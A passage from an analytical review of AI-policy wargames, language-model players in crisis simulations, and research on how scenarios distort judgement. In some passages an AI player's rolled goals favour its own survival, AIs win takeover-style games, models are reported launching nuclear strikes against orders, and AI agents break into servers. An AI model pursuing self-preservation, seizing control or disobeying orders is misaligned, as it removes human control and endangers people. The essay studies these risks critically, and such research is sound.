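| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI changes the biological threat fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them |
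| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy | Whether workers will lose their jobs faster than safety nets can cope |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals use a state-backed AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes available to download | When the attacks become a national crisis, and how to act against a company the state has funded |

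In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended heavily on what they believed about AGI, even though all of them had received the same briefing. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Running such a game only once can therefore mislead, because a different group of players could reverse the advice.

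Players in the American and European games often wanted the government to be able to assess AI systems without relying on the companies that made them. This came up in three quite different crises, so it is more convincing than a finding from a single scenario. But each scenario included a technical question that officials could not answer independently. In the European exercises, for instance, the government had only the developer's assessment of FlowGPT's risks.

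The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis at all and afterwards wanted agreed thresholds for declaring one, while the American players mostly argued about who was to blame. The games' different scripts are at least as good an explanation for this as nationality. The American players faced an attack that had killed 26 people in one city, which was obviously a crisis, whereas the growing wave of cybercrime in the European game might not have been one.

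RAND also writes both turns in advance, so players get the same news in the second turn whatever they decided in the first. This keeps the runs comparable and the game short. But it also means the games can show which responses officials want but not whether those responses would work.

### A player as the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise gives the players much more influence over the story. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon session with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months of the story.

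Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values. The possible results include goals that match what humans want, goals that conflict with it and mixtures of the two. His roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good but was not evil. Drawing the goals at random keeps the organisers from deciding in advance that the AI is hostile. They still choose the possible goals and the odds of each, so a count of how often the AI turned on humanity would partly reflect those choices.

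Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he does. This could make the game too easy for the humans. The game could also be too hard, because the facilitator has to judge what a machine that nobody has built could do. If the AI player announces a plan to talk a president into handing over control of the army, the facilitator has no past case that would settle whether it works.

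Changing a game's starting assumptions can change who wins. In one variant, America's leaders were unusually competent and alarmed about AI, and humanity won easily after they negotiated a pause. In another, China's leaders had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence, so it had little to offer an American government that refused to slow down. These were single games, but the results followed quite directly from the choice of which government would have competent, alarmed leaders.

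The exercise also takes its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project based partly on earlier games. Those earlier games may well have improved the plot, since players think of moves that authors miss. But a similar race in new games would add little support for the story's dates, because the players are given those dates as part of the premise.

### Writing a story in which the policy works

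Role-play needs a group of people, but a single author can carry out scenario scrutiny, the story-writing test behind *AI 2040*, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project also has the author ask whether every actor has already done everything that would serve its interests. If a company in the story obeys a rule it could profit greatly from breaking, the author has to explain why.

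In one of the project's examples, AI takes over office work and the government retrains office workers for manual jobs. The scenario's author then has to work out how many such jobs exist and how long AI systems, which now do the AI research, will take to automate those too. A proposal that seemed sensible because it had worked in earlier transitions may fail when the scenario is carried further.

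The method changed the project's own plan. While drafting *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that could outperform the best human coders. They then realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an earlier section to the story in which a crash programme develops this technology, and gave developing it a higher priority in their advice for the present.

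Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* sets out the chain of steps on which the finished plan depends. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. It calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to produce a dangerous advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose within that time.

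This gives critics something definite to attack. If inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the hidden share would be more than three times as large and the agreement would have less time to work. A general call for a treaty with China contains no such number. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) argues that other groups' plans are hard to judge because nobody has publicly worked through them in as much detail, so they may contain unnoticed contradictions.

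The project acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make its author overconfident and too attached to one future. It therefore treats scrutiny as a minimum requirement and calls for policies that would also work in other plausible futures. One reader objected to the question about interests because some leaders act on ego or whim. The objection is fair, and it applies more generally to authors' ideas of what is plausible.

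Tabletop exercises can correct some of this, as the project also notes, because each player pursues the aims of one role. A written plan can simply state that China signs a treaty, but a person playing China may refuse to sign. Whether that refusal is informative depends on how well the player understands China.

### Findings that come from the rules

Some results of these games would be hard to avoid under their rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They report, as one of their main insights for policymakers, that governments are always catching up. The players' choices contributed to this result, since government teams could have regulated early and mostly didn't, but the designers determined how large a problem they faced.

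The safety dice are another case. If several teams deploy radically transformative AI, each rolls separately, and a single failure spoils the ending. If each system has a probability p of being safe and the rolls are independent, the chance that all n systems are safe is:

pⁿ

With an illustrative p of 0.8, the chance of a good result is 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. A game in which several teams finish together is therefore more dangerous than one with a single winner, even if every team is equally careful. The same may be true in the real world, but the games are not evidence for it.

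Facilitators' rulings have a similar effect. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then report that full nationalisation is easier in China. Most political scientists would probably agree, but this result mainly reflects what the facilitators already thought. The three facilitators also handled some cases differently, including nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are neither fully comparable nor independent.

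Players who know that a game is about to end have less reason to keep their promises, because nobody can punish them later. This may explain some of the broken treaties, many of which collapsed in the closing minutes. The approaching end may also explain why no team delayed deployment. A real company can wait six months and deploy a safer system, but a team that waits at the end of the game may never get another chance.

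### What repetition shows

Repeating a game shows how a certain kind of player responds to a certain premise, but not how likely that premise is. All four runs of Robot Insurgency involved rogue AI agents because RAND had put them in the script, and more runs of the same script would involve them too.

The same applies to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' most striking result. Suppose all 43 games had reached the point of deployment and had been independent of one another. Even if the true chance of a delay were p in each game, there could be no delays at all, with probability:

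(1 − p)⁴³

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.067, so the results would be hard to reconcile with a delay rate much above 7%. If only the 17 documented games count, the limit rises to about 16%. Both figures describe players of Intelligence Rising. The board of a real AI company could be much more or less likely to delay, and more games would not help to estimate that likelihood.

Repetition is better at finding ideas that most groups miss. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups raised the problem of compromised communications. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing such a problem, one group will probably miss it, four groups have a 68% chance of catching it, and ten have a 94% chance. The idea can be valuable even if nobody knows how likely a robot insurgency is, because officials can check whether their emergency communications depend on the same networks as everything else.

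### Players, low stakes and compressed time

The people who played these games were not representative of the people who would make the decisions. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and four were for groups at AI companies. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same session.

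The most important roles may be the ones players understand least. In Intelligence Rising, players mainly came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing China. They portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. The facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of the idea of China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protected Western countries' autonomy. That change of mind rests partly on how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, although they were familiar with both.

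Players also face no real consequences for starting a war, so the few nuclear strikes in Intelligence Rising are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. One advantage of the low stakes is that officials can admit they have no plan, which would be much more embarrassing in a real crisis.

Players also have little time. An Intelligence Rising game took four to five hours on average and covered most of a decade. RAND's players had two hours to act out two meetings of a top government committee in Washington. Real officials would have staff, lawyers and intelligence reports, and some would stall. The short time probably makes players look more decisive than a government would be. It also leaves little room to build trust, a slow process that Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider essential to a good outcome.

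The organisers have answers to much of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of their study's weaknesses themselves, including that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote it up. They would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games. They made AI progress faster than they expected so that players would take rapid change seriously and the geopolitics would stay familiar, and later found that the fast version was surprisingly accurate. At RAND, Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues defend the two-hour format by saying it lets them hear from a wider range of people.

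The argument that role-play helps people prepare is a good defence of a list of missing plans. It gives weaker support to general claims about the world, such as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' conclusion that good futures almost always require competitors to coordinate. It also doesn't show which preparations are worth their cost. The players in Robot Insurgency asked for faster attribution, backup systems, a secure way to communicate and a private channel to China, but they didn't have to choose among them.

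Smith and colleagues say they may give players in future runs some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack, to see whether these help. The four published runs cannot show this because the players differed and RAND made small changes to the scenario along the way. A proper comparison would assign groups at random to play with or without the new capability, and have their decisions judged by someone who did not know which version they had played. With 20 groups for each version and about 13 players in a group, it would take more than 500 people. Few organisers can recruit that many senior officials for an afternoon, which is one reason to try language models as players.

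## Language models as players in exercises

A language model is available at any hour and for the full length of an exercise. Organisers use language models to play the opponent of a human team, to replace all the players so that a game can run hundreds of times, or to run a game for one person.

### Giving a model a role

A language model doesn't retain its earlier moves between turns, so the software has to send it a full briefing every turn. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program from IQT Labs in which each player's briefing contains a history of the game, a description of the player's character and goals, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Organisers keep information secret by giving each player a separate history that leaves out anything that player should not see.

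*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate design for a nuclear crisis game. Each turn, a model announced a move and privately chose its actual move, which could be different, so it could bluff. Its memory of the opponent gave more weight to recent moves, except that major betrayals stayed prominent however old they were.

In Snow Globe, a "control" agent adjudicates by taking everyone's plans and writing a story about what happens over a period such as the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions was enough to produce events that no player had ordered. The control sometimes repeated itself or invented plans for the players, but a person can take over its role or any other.

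*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave the adjudicator less discretion. Its simulated countries chose from 27 actions, each of which changed figures such as military strength by a fixed amount. A separate model then summarised the consequences.

### An AI Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an AI play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the institute used an off-the-shelf model, "ChatGPT 4.0". In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

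The model's instructions assigned weights to several Russian institutions, with the greatest weight for Putin's regime. They also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to make one national decision in each of five turns. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The NATO players split over whether to press on or hold back. The AI did well at creating such dilemmas, which is a large part of an opponent's job.

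It also made factual mistakes that the gamemaster missed. For example, it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed the AI's behaviour. They recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and pressure short of war as typically Russian, but many found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader personally or reacted out of proportion. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's personality. No human team played Russia under the same conditions, so the exercise does not show whether the AI was a better or worse opponent than a person.

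### Replacing the whole group

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human and simulated players in a game about a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, with 80 games for each configuration. A single model wrote the discussion for a whole six-person team and then the team's decisions.

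For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The same was true of only ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, although both are more capable models. These counts may overstate how similar the models were to the humans, because a sample of this size can miss small differences.

The simulated discussions were much less like human ones. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices, so such a simulation can't show how a different group of leaders would handle the crisis.

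The leaders' characters did matter in Snow Globe. Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two countries 20 times for each pairing of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were hawks. The difference between one and 14 is far too large to be chance, but if the first two pairings were equally likely to lead to war, a gap as large as that between one and four would still appear about a third of the time.

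The two studies described character differently, which may explain why they disagree. Snow Globe's doves had instructions to avoid war "at all costs", while its hawks could start one to achieve their goals. Lamparth and colleagues described their players' traits but did not give them goals. Snow Globe therefore showed that its models followed instructions, which is useful but doesn't show that they can imitate a personality.

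### Newer models in other games

Rivera and colleagues had eight simulated countries interact for 14 turns, and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. All five models tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

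The main studies from 2026 use newer models but different games, so they are not strict replications. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

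GPT-5.2 did better in games with deadlines, and Claude did worse. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of the six with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

Models launched an all-out nuclear attack three times. The software occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this caused two of the attacks. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move.

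*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises. The models looked much more restrained than those in Payne's games, and each chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Part of the contrast arises because each game involved many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made some 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the stories or the models, or from the pressure that builds up over a long game.

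Neither study had people do the same task as the models, so neither shows whether newer models have become more like human experts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with recent models in simplified races to develop AI, and reports that people vary more while models adopt extreme policies. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that in repeated cooperation games, a simulated group can resemble a human group overall even though its members don't behave like individual people. Overall resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the simulation would still match human behavior if the rules changed.

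### Exercises for one person

A small group that met in India in 2025 built a free browser game about misinformation during an election. The player chooses a role, receives secret objectives and must pursue them with limited resources while keeping the public's trust. An AI game master tells the story, plays all the other characters and decides the outcome of each action, so one person can practise without a facilitator or a dozen colleagues.

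The game's builders want to teach people how governments, companies and others fail to coordinate in a crisis. They ask whether a game with only one human can do that, and whether an AI should decide the results. Since the same AI plays the rivals and decides who succeeds, a bad plan may work because it makes a good story or because the model agrees too readily with the player. A player who wins easily can check for this by trying the same plan with a different adjudicator.

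*AgentBnB* (2025) applies the idea to a narrower subject, turning the cybersecurity exercise Backdoors & Breaches into a browser game with AI agents and an assistant that looks up teaching material. Advice on a computer break-in is easier to check than a story about how voters will react. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) cites warnings that simulations can make speculation look concrete and give decision-makers misplaced confidence. A vivid single-player game could easily do this because there are no other players to object.

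### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand observations

When organisers repeat an exercise with new people, each group brings different knowledge and habits. A thousand simulated runs usually share the same model, instructions and rules, and differ mainly because the model's answers vary randomly. Researchers can use these runs to estimate precisely how often that set-up leads to war, but not how much the result depends on the set-up.

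Suppose an organiser tries k set-ups and runs each one m times. If the set-ups are a random sample of the reasonable ones, the variance of the average war rate is:

s²/k + v/(km)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true war rates across set-ups, and v is the average variance of a single run within a set-up. If the average war rate is 50% and s is 15 percentage points, running one set-up 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 15 points, almost all of it from the choice of set-up. Running 100 set-ups ten times each also takes 1,000 runs but cuts the standard error to about two points.

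Even the smaller figure applies only to the simulated world. If every set-up contains the same mistake about how Beijing makes decisions, more runs will repeat the mistake.

Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 answers but sensibly treated their 151 scenarios as the units of analysis, because answers to versions of the same scenario are related.

### Changing one thing at a time

A sensitivity test should begin by rerunning the exercise unchanged, to show how much the results vary by chance. The organiser can then change the model, the wording or the rules, one at a time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and placed different countries in the same crisis. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a game about Greenland with and without a framing that emphasised coercion.

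In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed the rules of a simple game in which each player can attack or do nothing. Four models played 320 games, each ending at the first attack or after ten rounds.

| What changed | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the order of the options | Jensen and colleagues | All five answers agreed for 43% of escalation questions |
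| The model | Jensen and colleagues | Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers |
| The country | Jensen and colleagues | The average rate was 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea |
| The framing | *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | Escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% |
| The rules | Chupilkin | War broke out in 65% of basic games, 42.5% with messages between players, 81.3% with a third player and 100% when players knew which round was last |

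Some of these changes should affect the answer. Pakistan's nuclear doctrine differs from India's, for example, so identical advice to both would be suspicious. Other changes, such as reordering the options, should make no difference. An organiser should decide beforehand which changes ought to matter, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

The list of options needs testing too. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had not allowed.

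In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested the adjudicator on 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players followed a script, and Epstein kept the die rolls the same. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target, it required a 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

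Rerunning an AI adjudicator changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Organisers who want consistent rulings may therefore gain more from giving the adjudicator a written rule to start from than from choosing the best model. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right.

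A panel of four AI adjudicators reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. The totals alone would not show that different players were now succeeding. In a live game the effects could be larger, since one changed ruling can alter every later move.

### Does a realistic player behave like the real one?

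The Russia specialists' assessments are good evidence that the AI resembled their idea of Russia in some ways and not in others, but much weaker evidence of what Russia would do. Language models learn from text that includes specialists' books and articles, so the AI and its judges may make the same mistakes. Specialists can also be wrong about what is plausible. Many doubted in early 2022 that Russia would launch a full invasion of Ukraine, and might have marked down an AI that ordered one in an exercise.

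Improving the AI with the specialists' help could make their approval less informative. Wolfe recommends instructing the AI to be sensitive to humiliation and inclined toward brinkmanship. The same specialists would probably then find it more Russian, but mainly because it would be following their description.

As a useful first step, specialists could rate moves without knowing whether they came from the AI, from human experts playing Russia or from real governments in little-known past crises. This would remove any prejudice for or against machines, but it would still measure only how realistic the moves seemed.

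To test how well the AI predicts a government's behaviour, organisers would have to fix its instructions in advance, record the probability it assigns to each possible next move, and wait to see what the government does. They should compare its accuracy with that of the specialists' predictions and of a simple rule, such as expecting the government to do what it did last time. Nobody can do this yet for a government facing transformative AI, but decisions on matters such as chip exports come up often enough for a trial.

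## How working through scenarios changes people's judgement

However a team produces a scenario, its readers have to decide how much of it to believe. Suppose a story about AI has five steps. AI takes over most programming, this triples the pace of AI research, an American company pulls a year ahead of its rivals, China steals the company's best model, and Washington takes control of the company. The writers think each step is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then:

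0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Multiplying is correct even though the steps influence one another, because each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For the whole story to be 80% likely, each step would need to be almost 96% likely. Readers seldom notice how fast the probability falls, since each step is believable on its own.

The 33% is the probability of this path only. The US government might also take control of an AI company after a terrorist attack or a bankruptcy, so the overall probability of a takeover is higher. Readers who confuse the two probabilities may believe the whole path because the ending seems likely, or dismiss the ending because the path has so many steps.

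### Adding a cause

A detailed story can even seem more likely than one of its own parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

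The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens in every future where both events happen. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high. The table also includes a second question put to the forecasters and one put to 245 students. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large answers.

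| Who answered | Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and relations suspended | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

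Tversky and Kahneman think the cause misleads people because it brings an easier question to mind. People who read about an invasion of Poland wonder how likely a diplomatic break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both events will happen.

In one study, students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination, which is a mistake because it counts only some of the men who had had a heart attack. Their average estimate for the combination was 45%. Other students, who were asked the easier question of what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. The students who made the mistake had apparently not just answered this easier question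 instead, but it may have influenced them.

An explanation can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under investigation again, and ranked several things the police might conclude. 23% of students ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the possibility was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to raise the judged probability if it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted, and scenario writers work hard to find motives like this.

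### How serious is the fallacy?

One objection is that people read more into the short version than it states. A forecaster might take "suspension of relations" to mean a suspension without an invasion. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* answers that each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so nothing suggested that reading. Tversky and Kahneman also found a similar mistake when money was at stake. They offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they picked from a list came up in 20 rolls of a die. Of these students, 65% picked a sequence that contained a shorter one on the list, although the shorter one would win whenever the longer one did.

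Because the two estimates came from separate groups, it is also true that no individual forecaster contradicted himself or herself. Someone who had forgotten about Poland might have been right to raise the estimate of a diplomatic break after being reminded, and the lower figure would then be the mistake. Neither event happened in 1983, but when estimates are below 1%, the outcome of a single year cannot show which group was more accurate. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which one should change.

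The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the broader objection that many such biases can be "made to disappear" if people count cases rather than judge probabilities, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When the health question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, errors fell from 65% to 25%. They fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counting is harder for scenario readers because they have no comparable set of past cases of transformative AI.

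Tversky and Kahneman also admit that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates do not show how common the fallacy is elsewhere. In the best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller. People with advanced training in statistics did better only when the comparison was very obvious. Knowing statistics may therefore not protect readers of a scenario, who usually see the full story and nothing to compare it with.

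### Support theory

Listing several ways for something to happen can also make it seem likelier. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description brings evidence to mind, which gives it a certain amount of support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

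A more detailed description of the same event usually has more support, because it brings to mind things that the short description did not.

Suppose, for example, that a reader's support for "the American government takes over an AI company by 2030" is 2, and their support for "it does not" is 8. The judged probability of a takeover is then 2/(2+8), or 20%. In a workshop, the reader works through three kinds of takeover: after a cyberattack, after a bankruptcy and during a war with China. If each has a support of 1, total support for a takeover is 3, and the judged probability rises to 3/(3+8), or 27%.

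Asking about each kind separately can raise the total further. If the reader compares each kind with "anything else", and support for "anything else" stays at 8, each kind gets a probability of 1/9, or 11%. The three add up to 33%, although the reader has learned nothing new about the government. The theory predicts this pattern, called subadditivity, in which the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than the judged probability of the whole.

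The effect also works in the opposite direction. If the workshop had instead described ways a takeover might not happen, such as companies suing, Congress refusing to pay or officials settling for regulation, support for "it does not" might have risen from 8 to 12. The probability of a takeover would then have fallen to 2/14, or 14%.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. The theory gives scenario teams good reason to worry about how much space each future gets. Most scenario sets describe upheavals at length but give a future in which little changes only a paragraph, or omit it, as Polyscene does by design. A reader who estimates probabilities after working through such a set will probably overestimate the chance of upheaval.

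### Tetlock's branching futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave political experts the same problem. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected experts' forecasts over almost 20 years and placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who combine many smaller ideas, doubt grand theories and change their minds more readily. The foxes had forecast more accurately, so scenario exercises might have seemed unlikely to harm their judgement.

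In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up over Quebec. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1, as they should. They then considered a much larger number of detailed futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness between the two sides. The probabilities for these futures should have added up to no more than 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

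The experts then had to adjust their probabilities to add up to 1, which made them consistent but did not remove the distortion. In an invented example, an expert begins with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After considering detailed futures of both kinds, the expert gives probabilities that total 0.90 for staying together and 0.68 for breaking up. Dividing both by their sum, 1.58, gives 57% and 43%. The chance of a break-up has more than doubled because considering the detailed futures raised its total more than the total for staying together. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.19.

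The foxes generally did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) points out that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. Specialists can probably think of a way for almost any branch to come true, so every branch seems to deserve some probability. The hedgehogs avoided this error by dismissing the odd possibilities. Caplan adds that consultants seem too confident when they sell scenarios as a cure for overconfidence.

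The Canadian case is less clear evidence that the foxes' judgement had got worse. In the 1995 referendum, 49.4% of Quebec's voters supported sovereignty, so it was reasonable for a forecaster to take the possibility more seriously. But probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens. The result is most relevant to teams that ask participants how likely each scenario is, which many workshops never do.

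In a master class published by Edge, Tetlock warns that scenarios can lead people to give too much probability to too many possibilities, but he recommends them for thinking about the past. After an event happened, many of the experts in his study remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Imagining how history might have gone differently helps people remember how uncertain they had been.

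### The search for benefits

Advocates of scenario planning worry more about people who are too sure of one expected future. They have published many success stories and few experiments. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) observes that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". By 2023, Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette had published a review of reviews on the subject.

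Experiments are much scarcer. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three used students. These were by Paul Schoemaker (1993), a leading writer on scenario planning; Kuhn and Sniezek (1996); and Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*.

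| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Gave ranges for figures such as a company's profit margin, before and after using scenarios | The ranges became wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades, with or without scenarios | Those who used scenarios were more confident |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 graduate management students | Went through a full scenario process, part of one, or neither | Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality |

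Schoemaker's students became less sure of their forecasts, which is an improvement only if they were too sure before. Widening a manager's 90% ranges will improve their calibration if they contain the true figure half the time, but will make them less useful if they already contain it 90% of the time. His experiments also had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges because they had to think about the question again.

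Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and found that confidence rose. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the design or the topics may explain the disagreement, since Schoemaker's students chose issues they already knew about. The two experiments also measured different things. A person can easily become more confident in a single best guess about Chicago's murder rate after reading a story that explains it.

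Framing bias means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, managers may prefer a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs to one that loses 400. Scenario planning might reduce this bias by making people consider a decision from several angles. Meissner and Wulf also found that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools, but the participants were students rating their own decisions. Wu's comparison of AI-assisted workshops had the same weakness. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, add that students working on a simplified case may not respond as executives would to a real one.

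### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning on people with relevant experience. They ran one-day workshops for three American transport organisations: a state department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants included company executives, officials and academics, and the organisers told them their advice would be used in real planning for the next 30 years.

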